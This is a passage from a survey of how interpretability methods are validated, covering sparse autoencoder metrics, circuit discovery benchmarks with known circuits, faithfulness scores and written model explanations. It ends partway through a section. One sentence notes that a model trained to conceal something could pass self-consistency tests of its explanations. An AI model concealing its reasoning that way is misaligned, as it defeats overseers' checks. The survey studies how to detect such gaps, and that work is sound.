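If the two designs recovered real features as they did in Song and colleagues' synthetic test, the more stable one would be the worse choice. But the ranking by consistency depends on the setup. Song and colleagues got the opposite ranking on another small language model, Pythia-160M, where TopK was among the most consistent designs, with a PW-MCC of about 0.80. They had chosen each design's settings to maximise PW-MCC, and their standard autoencoders had many rarely active features, which tend to match poorly between training runs.

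Disagreement between runs can also mislead. Gerasimov and colleagues generated synthetic 32-dimensional activity from 100 features. Eighty features had their own directions, and TopK recovered them almost perfectly in every run. The other twenty all lay in a single plane, and the directions found for them recurred across runs only about a quarter of the time. The runs partly recovered the plane but divided it along different axes. Their disagreement correctly indicates that the individual directions are unreliable, but it hides this partial recovery.

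Gerasimov and colleagues also report a case where checking for agreement gave the right result. They trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, and found few stable features. A common automatic test of interpretability still gave high scores. In this test, one language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. A feature that responds to a particular word can pass even in an untrained network.

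### Scores that nearly random dictionaries can earn

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the internal metrics that researchers use more often than agreement. They first generated synthetic activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time, and gave four sparse autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

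When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a batch of examples instead of in each one, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Almost all the features they recovered were common ones. The designs explained similar amounts of variance because common features account for most of the activity.

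Korznikov and colleagues then turned to a real model, Gemma-2-2B, and built three baselines by restricting what an autoencoder could learn:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the random weights that determine what activates each feature stay fixed, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine with its random start must stay at or above 0.8.

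The baselines scored almost as high as fully trained autoencoders on automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing tests whether a few dictionary features can identify a concept. In causal editing, a tester changes dictionary features so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still treats French as the city's language.

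The soft-frozen decoder's results were closest to those of the trained version. Each of its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with over 2,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, but a turn of that size can raise its cosine with the feature to about 0.6. A soft-frozen dictionary can therefore learn a good deal. With the decoder fully frozen, the gap was much larger on some tests. Causal editing scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained version, and explained variance for one design was 0.58, compared with 0.85.

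On sparse probing, however, even the autoencoder with a fully frozen decoder matched the trained one at one setting, where both scored 0.70. Sparse probing uses only the encoder's output, so the decoder's directions don't affect it once training is over. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

Freezing the autoencoder's directions would make PW-MCC misleading too. If every run started from the same random directions and kept them, PW-MCC would be exactly 1, although the directions would contain nothing learned from the model. Similarly, fixing LIME's random seed makes its explanations repeatable without making them more accurate.

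### A more realistic synthetic benchmark

The synthetic data described so far leave out much of what makes real features hard to separate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger benchmark that generates activity of 768 numbers in four steps:

1. Draw 16,384 random directions, and make a few features common and most of them rare.
2. Choose which features are active in each example, with correlations between them.
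3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees. "Golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't be active together.
4. Give each active feature a random strength and add up the directions.

On average, 34 features are active at a time. A true feature's cosine with the nearest other true feature averages about 0.15, so chance inflates MCC far less than in Song and colleagues' small experiments. The recommended dictionary has 4,096 features, deliberately fewer than the number of true features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe real dictionaries always have fewer features than the model does.

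Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five designs, and none recovered the features fully. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train a series of nested dictionaries from small to large, recovered them best despite poor explained variance. Matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to account for the remaining activity, had the best explained variance but poor recovery. When the features were represented in fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, matching pursuit's explained variance rose while its recovery fell.

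For most designs, the scores hardly varied over five training runs, so an unlucky random start doesn't explain why the autoencoders recovered the features only partly. Missing information doesn't explain it either, because simple classifiers trained with the correct answers detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, whereas the best autoencoder reached about 0.88.

### Chanin's audit of the standard metrics

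In May 2026 Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used this benchmark to check the metrics in SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, using five designs with seven limits on the number of active features, and rebuilt three of the metrics for synthetic features:

- **Sparse probing** picks the few dictionary features most informative about a concept and trains a simple classifier on them. The score is the classifier's accuracy.
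- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** starts from classifiers for several related classes, such as four professions. It sets to zero the *N* dictionary features that matter most to one classifier. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the others.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts from a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. It sets to zero the *N* dictionary features most associated with gender. The score measures how much of the bias disappears.

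A dictionary of size 4,096 should learn the 4,096 most common true features. Chanin used tasks about the rarer features as negative controls, where a sound metric's scores should not depend on the dictionary's quality. The audit also included a perfect oracle, an autoencoder with the true directions and exact strengths of those 4,096 features.

The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and GT-MCC across the 35 trained autoencoders. Each setting is the number of dictionary features that the metric uses or sets to zero, which is 1, 4 or 16 for sparse probing and 10, 100 or 500 for TPP and SCR.

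| Metric and task | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single rare features (control) | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of rare features (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
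| TPP, rare features (control) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing is a reasonably good measure of how well an autoencoder recovers the true features, but it gives good autoencoders nearly identical scores. When it used 16 dictionary features to detect a single true one, almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

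At its usual setting of 10, TPP has no relation to GT-MCC. The correlation improves at higher settings, but at every setting it is higher on the control features, which the dictionary isn't expected to contain. Chanin suspects that TPP picks up some mixing of common and rare features.

SCR has a fairly good correlation at its usual setting, which also sets 10 features to zero, but it ranks the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. At 500 features, it tends to rank better dictionaries lower. One possible reason is that an accurate dictionary may represent gender with a single feature. Setting 10 or 500 features to zero then removes many that have little to do with gender, and some of those may be needed to recognise a doctor. A blurred dictionary spreads gender over many features, so it loses less when they are removed.

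Chanin's audit compares autoencoders with the truth in two ways, using GT-MCC and an F1 score for whether each learned feature is active at the right times. Allowing more features to be active usually lowered F1 but left GT-MCC level or slightly higher, so the two can rank the same autoencoders differently. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it follows either one, which is a generous criterion. TPP at its usual setting still fails, and its correlation with F1 is −0.69.

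Automatic interpretability and causal editing need real text or a real model, so Chanin couldn't compare them with a known dictionary. Instead, Chanin took a real autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder so that each feature had another feature's direction, which made the dictionary useless for editing the model or reconstructing its activity. Sparse probing scored 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it, and automatic interpretability scored 0.790 both times, because both scores depend only on the encoder. Sparse probing can follow GT-MCC among normally trained autoencoders because training improves the encoder and decoder together, but it doesn't detect a bad decoder when the encoder is good.

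Causal editing and SCR did detect the shuffle, with scores falling from 0.697 to 0.290 and from 0.208 to about zero, respectively. SCR thus resembles the metrics in Selbæk and Hammer's experiment that could detect a damaged explanation but were poor at identifying which undamaged one was better.

The audit didn't include PW-MCC, so agreement between runs hasn't been tested comparably on a large panel of autoencoders. The direct evidence for it comes from Song and colleagues' much smaller experiments.

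### Do the metrics at least give repeatable scores?

Chanin tested repeatability separately by scoring one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the metric's random seed, so any variation came from the metric. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score.

| Metric | Variation between repeats |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.3% |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.5% |
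| TPP, 10 features | 39% |
| TPP, 500 features | 2.8% |
| SCR, 10 features | 4.4% |
| SCR, 100 features | 4.5% |
| SCR, 500 features | 6.2% |

The SCR rows show that similarly reliable scores can differ in validity. The scores with 10 and 100 features are almost equally repeatable, but on the synthetic benchmark their correlations with GT-MCC are +0.65 and −0.15, respectively. TPP with 500 features is more repeatable than either, but its score fell during training for all four autoencoders that Chanin tracked. Taken at face value, that decline would mean that training makes an autoencoder worse.

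Repeating a metric on one autoencoder also misses the variation between training runs. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of the Matryoshka design three times each and could confidently tell them apart on only 7 of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On several other scores, including SCR at its usual setting, a different version came first in each of the three training runs. The metrics also barely agreed on how to rank these similar autoencoders, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 on four very different ones.

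Finally, Chanin trained five new autoencoders on each of three variants of the benchmark to check whether the results depended on details of the synthetic data. Each cell gives a metric's rank correlation with GT-MCC.

| Variant | SCR, 10 features | Sparse probing, single features, 16 used |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths vary more | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Features are half as common | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features are 1.5 times as common | −0.10 | +1.00 |

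Chanin treats SCR's swing from +0.90 to −0.10 as a further reason to avoid it, and argues that sampling noise in the tasks can't explain so large a change. But with five autoencoders, moving one from first place to last reduces a perfect correlation to zero, and each variant had only one set of tasks. Sparse probing swings just as far, from 0 to +1.00. Chanin attributes its zero to an irregular relation between GT-MCC and the number of active features in that variant. That may be right, but a similar irregularity could have affected SCR. The case against SCR is stronger on the main panel of 35, where changing one setting reversed the ranking.

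## Circuits in transformers with known mechanisms

Testing whether a method finds a network's circuit, the parts that carry out a task, requires a working network whose circuit is already known. The synthetic activity used to test sparse autoencoders can't serve this purpose because it doesn't come from a model. Researchers build networks with known circuits as transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

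A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or letters, and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers add to these lists in turn. The heads move information between positions, and the MLP layers process each position separately. Researchers draw a connection, or edge, from each of these components to every later component that can use its output. A circuit is a subset of the components and edges.

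### A program compiled into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs computes, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It has three steps:

1. Mark each position with 1 if its letter is x and 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
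3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selected positions | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first lists the program's operations and the values each can take. It turns operations on single positions into MLP layers and operations that combine positions into attention heads. It then arranges the layers and heads in order and writes their weights, giving each quantity its own place in the residual stream.

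The compiled network has four layers. The first MLP layer computes the marks, and the second attention layer selects positions and averages. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing, and exist only because the two kinds of layer must alternate. The circuit has four edges:

- input to MLP layer, carrying the letters;
- input to attention layer, carrying the positions;
- MLP layer to attention layer, carrying the marks;
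- attention layer to output, carrying the fractions.

Compiled networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and no two features are stored in the same numbers. Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on them a minimum requirement for an explanation method, not a full validation.

They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a step that compresses the lists into fewer numbers. A compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compressed network seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original had a separate slot for each possible position. The compiled program was therefore no longer an exact description of the network.

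### A trained network that follows a stated computation

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers to carry out known programs. Their benchmark has 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. They match each component of the compiled circuit to a component in the same layer of the new network, then train the new network with three penalties:

- **Behaviour:** the network's output must be correct.
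- **Interchange:** replacing a matched component's activity with its activity from another input must change the output as it would in the program.
- **Strictness:** making the same replacement in an unmatched component must leave the output correct.

Suppose the network for the example program runs on "aaaa", where the correct output is 0 at every position. The trainer also runs the network on "xacx" and copies the output of the MLP layer that computes the marks into the "aaaa" run. The attention layer should now average the marks 1, 0, 0, 1 and produce 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If the trainer instead copies the output of a spare attention head, the network should still produce zeros.

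An earlier training method used only the first two penalties. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained that way could behave correctly and pass the interchange test even though unmatched components still influenced the output. In those cases, the stated circuit was only part of the real one. They trained their main networks with the strictness penalty until all replacements had the intended effect on validation data.

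The resulting weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. But the networks are very small and each runs only one algorithm, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components.

### Scoring a circuit against the reference

Suppose the reference circuit has 24 edges and a discovery method also returns 24, of which 18 are in the reference. Precision and recall are then both 18/24 = 0.75, and they are always equal when the two circuits are the same size. If the method had returned 36 edges with 20 correct, precision would be 20/36 = 0.56 and recall 20/24 = 0.83.

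Many methods give every edge an importance score and leave the user to choose a cutoff. To avoid depending on that choice, Gupta and colleagues use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen reference edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the reference. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random scores get 0.5 on average. They compared several discovery methods on 16 networks:

- **ACDC** tests edges one at a time and removes those whose removal hardly changes the output.
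- **EAP** (edge attribution patching) estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients.
- **EAP-IG** improves that estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs.
- **Subnetwork probing** learns which components to keep while penalising the number kept. A variant, Edge-SP, does this for edges.

ACDC scored significantly higher than EAP and both kinds of subnetwork probing, but not significantly higher than EAP-IG. An earlier comparison, which relied mainly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

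Part of this result may come from how the benchmark was built. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because the networks were trained to pass every replacement test. Small gradients put EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage they might not have on an ordinary language model.

### Circuit faithfulness

Nobody has a reference circuit for most behaviours of a language model, so researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They run the model with everything outside the circuit ablated and check how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

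*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty)),

where *m* measures the behaviour and "empty" means that every component is ablated. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Here *m* can be the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If this difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for the circuit being tested, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8.

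There are three common kinds of ablation:

- **Zero ablation** replaces a component's activity with zeros.
- **Mean ablation** replaces it with its average over many prompts.
- **Resampling** replaces it with its activity on another prompt, such as one with different names.

Mean ablation and resampling remove information that varies between prompts but keep information that stays the same, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, while zero ablation removes both.

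Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that a circuit's score depends heavily on the test settings. The researchers who found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's score difference. Miller and colleagues retested it with other reasonable settings. When they ablated edges instead of whole components, still distinguishing between word positions as in the original test, the typical score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Results also varied widely between prompts, so a good average could hide many poor matches.

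The choice of ablation can even change the reference circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this on a compiled network that, like the example above, computes the fraction of x's. The edge from the input to the attention layer carries only positions. These are the same in every prompt, so resampling the edge changes nothing and the circuit doesn't need it. Zero ablation removes the position information, so under that method the circuit does need the edge.

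The reference therefore has four edges under zero ablation and three under resampling. A perfect method based on resampling would return three edges, so its recall against the zero-ablation reference would be only 0.75. An earlier evaluation had this kind of mismatch. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference to the ablation, all three discovery methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly. Even though the program was known, the tester had to decide whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

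*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem by reporting six checks on each circuit instead of a single score.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether the more faithful of two circuits is also the better one. It used ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks with previously published circuits in models trained on text or code: IOI, choosing a later year, completing an acronym and completing the documentation of a Python function. The two circuits in each comparison were the same size, so neither had the advantage of keeping more of the model.

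Their main faithfulness score compares the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to each possible answer:

*F* = −average of Σ *p*(answer) × log(*p*(answer) / *q*(answer)),

where *p* is the model's probability and *q* the circuit's. Zero is a perfect match and lower values are worse. To decide which circuit was really better, they measured how often each gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts, always using resampling. For the task with years, they counted valid answers instead. They call it a misranking when *F* favors the circuit that does worse on this behavioural test.

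They first made circuits by replacing components of the reference circuits with others, from a single component up to 75% of them. The table pools all fourteen tasks. "Loss" is how many percentage points worse the preferred circuit did on the behavioural test than the other circuit, averaged over the misranked pairs.

| Ablation used for *F* | Reference against edited circuit: misranked | Loss | Two edited circuits: misranked | Loss |
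|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 3.4% | 0.45 | 3.7% | 2.91 |
| Mean | 7.8% | 3.50 | 8.3% | 7.38 |
| Zero | 29.1% | 30.05 | 33.0% | 28.79 |

Under zero ablation, *F* misranked about 70% of the pairs of edited circuits on InterpBench tasks 93 and 111, which is worse than choosing at random. *F* was much more reliable under resampling, particularly for large differences. It made no ranking errors in the 420 comparisons between a reference and a circuit with half of its components replaced.

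InterpBench's training method probably explains some of the trouble with zero ablation. The strictness penalty stops unmatched components from passing on anything that varies between inputs, but they can still contribute a constant that the rest of the network relies on. Zero ablation removes that constant, while resampling preserves it. Gupta and colleagues had already found that components outside the reference affected the output under zero ablation, and acknowledged that their reference circuits might not be entirely correct. The training method can't be the whole explanation, because zero ablation also misranked 53.4% of pairs on the task with years, which uses an ordinary GPT-2.

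Geng and colleagues then compared circuits found with four discovery methods, pairing only circuits from the same method and task. All of these results use resampling.

| Method | Pretrained models: misranked | Loss | InterpBench: misranked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

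Most of the errors behind the rates of 13.2% to 24.4% are between nearly equal circuits, so they are less serious than the rates suggest. Each test prompt was run with three different replacement prompts, so for a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one percentage point is three answers out of 300. EAP-IG's circuits for the task with years scored 99.7% on average, so there was little difference between them. Some of the misrankings may therefore reflect chance differences between the two sets of prompts.

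Others occur because *F* measures how close a circuit's probabilities are to the model's, while the behavioural test checks whether the circuit gives the same answer. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. Circuit A gives 0.48 and 0.52, so its probabilities are close but its answer is different. Circuit B gives 0.95 and 0.05, so its answer is the same but it is far too confident. *F* is −0.01 for A and −0.69 for B, so it ranks A higher, while the behavioural test ranks B higher. Geng and colleagues would count this as a misranking, but someone studying how the model divides probability between the two names could reasonably choose A.

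Larger errors did occur, and comparing several metrics did not reliably reveal them. Geng and colleagues made 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits in the pretrained models across the three kinds of ablation. In 1,354 of them, *F* and two other faithfulness metrics all ranked the worse circuit as better, and the loss was at least five points in 144 of those.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute many of the errors to what they call context distortion. Ablation, which is meant to isolate a circuit, also changes the inputs that the circuit's components receive. In the x-counting network, zeroing the positions leaves the attention layer unchanged but removes its information about which letters came earlier, so it averages over the wrong ones. When two circuits are compared, the one less affected by such changes may score higher even if it is further from what the model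 normally does.

To test this explanation, they chose 100 pairs with a loss of at least half a point, all misranked on both the original and the new prompts. For each pair, they restored the intact model's signals on some of the ablated connections and left the circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 sets of connections on the original prompts, then checked whether the sets that corrected the ranking also did so on the new prompts.

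This reversed 96 of the 100 errors, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred under resampling. Restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough in 60 cases. In this setting, the typical successful repair restored the missing inputs of a single component.

The experiment shows that the ablated surroundings can determine which circuit ranks higher, but it is weaker evidence that they caused 96% of the errors. A close ranking has many chances to flip in fifty attempts, so the result also depends on how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues add that the restored signals may contain information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself. They therefore present restoration as a way to diagnose errors, not as a better faithfulness score.

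### What "worse" means in these comparisons

Geng and colleagues define the better circuit by its held-out behaviour, not by its overlap with a reference circuit, although ten of the tasks have known circuits. Like faithfulness, held-out behaviour is measured by ablating the rest of the model. Their misranking rates therefore show how often two internal metrics rank circuits differently, not how often faithfulness ranks an incorrect mechanism higher. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without containing the actual mechanism.

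Gupta and colleagues' results show that a circuit can match a model's answers without being the circuit they built into it. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's circuits matched the model's answers more often on average than the built-in reference circuit did, and on the tenth both scored 100%. The behavioural test therefore usually ranks the correct circuit lower. On Task 111, edited circuits with 75% of the reference replaced still gave the model's answer 90% of the time, so a good score on that task is weak evidence that the mechanism is present.

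The editing experiment allows a rough comparison with the known answer. A circuit with 75% of its edges replaced has a precision and recall of about 0.25 against the reference. On tasks 93 and 111, all 30 such circuits scored above the reference on faithfulness measured with zero ablation, and none did with resampling. The overlap is approximate because Geng and colleagues had to convert InterpBench's circuits from components to edges. They kept every outgoing edge of each component, which turned 13 edges into 111 on task 93, and some of the added edges may do nothing. A direct test would compute the rank correlation between faithfulness and overlap across many circuits, using a reference defined with the same ablation.

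### Comparing circuits with one another

Researchers also compare circuits from two models, or from two stages of training, to find out whether the mechanism is the same. Sheng and Fu showed in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (July 2026) that the answer can depend on details that papers often leave out.

The researchers trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Some proofs need one rule and others combine several. The known answer covers only which rules each proof needs, because the researchers don't know which circuit the model uses.

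Sheng and Fu compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped heavily, but many heads had equal scores, and the software always broke ties in the same way. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell sharply.

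Suppose the same 50 heads tie for ten places in both models. Software that always picks the lowest-numbered heads will choose the same ten both times, a 100% overlap. If it picked at random, the two lists would share only two heads on average. Fixed tie-breaking produces the same kind of meaningless agreement as fixing LIME's random seed.

Sheng and Fu also tested one claim by intervening on the model instead of measuring overlap. They identified components that were in the circuit for combined proofs but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these components in the sparse model reduced its accuracy on combined proofs but mostly preserved its accuracy on single-rule proofs. This is better evidence than overlap that the components help combine rules, though other circuits might explain the same behaviour equally well.

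### Benchmarking without a reference circuit

Mueller and colleagues face the usual situation in MIB, a benchmark with four tasks in ordinary language models. They say they would compute precision and recall if they knew the true circuits. Instead, they ask each discovery method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and measure faithfulness at each size. They then calculate two areas:

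- **CPR** = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*
- **CMD** = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

Here *k*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the model's edges that are in the circuit. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size gets a CPR of 0.8 and a CMD of 0.2. If the faithfulness is 1.2 at every size, the CPR is 1.2 but the CMD is still 0.2. A method scores well on CPR by finding whatever helps the model perform the task. To score well on CMD, it has to match the full model, so it also has to include components that hurt the model's performance.

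Using many circuit sizes avoids an arbitrary cutoff. However, half of the range consists of circuits with more than half of the model's edges, and people usually want much smaller circuits.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one InterpBench-style network on IOI. Because its circuit is known, they could compute AUROC against it. Their results allow a rough check of whether methods that do well on faithfulness (lower CMD is better) also find the right edges (higher AUROC is better). The table shows five of the ten methods and a random baseline.

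| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between performance on AUROC and performance on CMD is about 0 for GPT-2 and 0.65 for Qwen-2.5. Patching every edge separately had the best CMD on GPT-2 but a worse AUROC than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples. The correlations are weak evidence either way, because the AUROC and CMD values come from different networks and only one network has a known circuit. Still, they show that a method's rank on a faithfulness leaderboard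 may be a poor predictor of how well it recovers a known circuit.

The second part of MIB tests whether a method can locate a specific quantity inside a model. For addition, the proposed quantity is the carried 1. A tester runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the supposed carry signal with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the method has located the signal correctly, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The best method achieved the predicted change 65% of the time in Llama-3.1. It is unclear from this figure whether the method searched poorly or the model doesn't add by carrying.

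*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition based on MIB, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. Filtering for consistent effects thus helped make circuits more faithful, but the competition scored only faithfulness, so its results can't show whether the filtering also made the circuits more correct.

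### Explaining what the components do

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to work out what each part computes. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether language models could do this. The benchmark uses 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. The source program gives each component's correct role, which Khan and colleagues recorded as one of five tags and a short description. In the x-counting network, the MLP layer is an "indicator" and the attention head is an "aggregator".

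The agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It observes a component's activity, proposes a role for the component, and writes and runs code to test it by ablation or replacement. If the test fails, the agent proposes another role. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the four models tested as agents, also grade the descriptions. Each description gets the lower of the two grades, which limits the effect of a model favoring its own answers.

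| Model | Correct tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Task identified | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. The benchmark has 120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads, and judging by the counts, each kind of component seems to have its own set of tags. If so, an agent that called every MLP layer a "mapper" and every attention head an "aggregator" would be right 64% of the time without running an experiment, nearly matching Qwen's 67%. An agent could also, in principle, identify the task from the five examples alone. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best model averaged only 0.59 on them.

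The stronger models usually proposed roles that fit their observations, and most failures occurred when they tried to test those proposals. Some test plans were incomplete, some code failed, and some proposals were never confirmed or rejected. More capable models have since appeared, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

Khan and colleagues also tested two of the models on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. Claude explained 8 of the 10 components correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. These scores compare the models' explanations with human researchers' account of the circuit, which could be incomplete or wrong.

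## Written explanations from language models with edited knowledge

Language models can explain their answers in writing, either afterward, in a post-hoc explanation, or beforehand, in step-by-step reasoning called a chain of thought.

Written explanations are easy to read but hard to check. A tester can alter the pixels highlighted in a heatmap or the components in a circuit, but an explanation like "I chose her because she has more experience" doesn't identify any part of the model to alter.

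Testers therefore look for contradictions in the model's behavior. Suppose a man and a woman apply for a nursing job, and a model picks the woman, with the explanation that she has more experience. The tester then swaps the applicants' sexes and changes nothing else. If the model now picks the other applicant, and the explanation is again experience, its explanations have left out something that affected the choice.

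### Self-consistency

Such a test can show that an explanation is false, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the explanation is true. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that the common faithfulness tests only compare a model's outputs with one another. They say these tests measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. One part of a network could produce the answer and another the explanation, and the two could agree even if the explanation doesn't describe how the network produced the answer. A model trained to conceal something could pass in the same way.

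Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the tests gave different results. Without correct answers, they could not say which test was right.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. They describe it as a small step towards the model's internals but still call it a measure of self-consistency. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, propose a metric that takes the model's internal computations into account. This addresses part of the objection, but such a metric can still be wrong.

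Some of the tests may not even check a necessary condition for faithfulness. Several damage a chain of thought and count the explanation as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. But a model that did work out 12 × 4 + 2 in two steps could redo the calculation without relying on the damaged text. Its answer would stay the same, and the test would wrongly count a true explanation as unfaithful.

### Two copies with different reasons

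Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create known answers by editing a model's knowledge. For example, they edit one copy of a model to give Berlin as the capital of France, and another to give London. Asked "Is Paris the capital of France?", both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" should be a correct explanation of the first copy's answer but not the second's, and the reverse should hold for the explanation that names London.

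The tester then takes one copy, scores both explanations with a faithfulness metric, and checks whether the true one scores higher. Diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does, with ties counting as half:

*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ *d*ᵢ,

where *n* is the number of pairs and *d*ᵢ is 1 if the metric prefers the true explanation, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 if it prefers the false one. With six wins, two ties and two losses, *D* is 0.7. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

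Zaman and Srivastava considered seven metrics:

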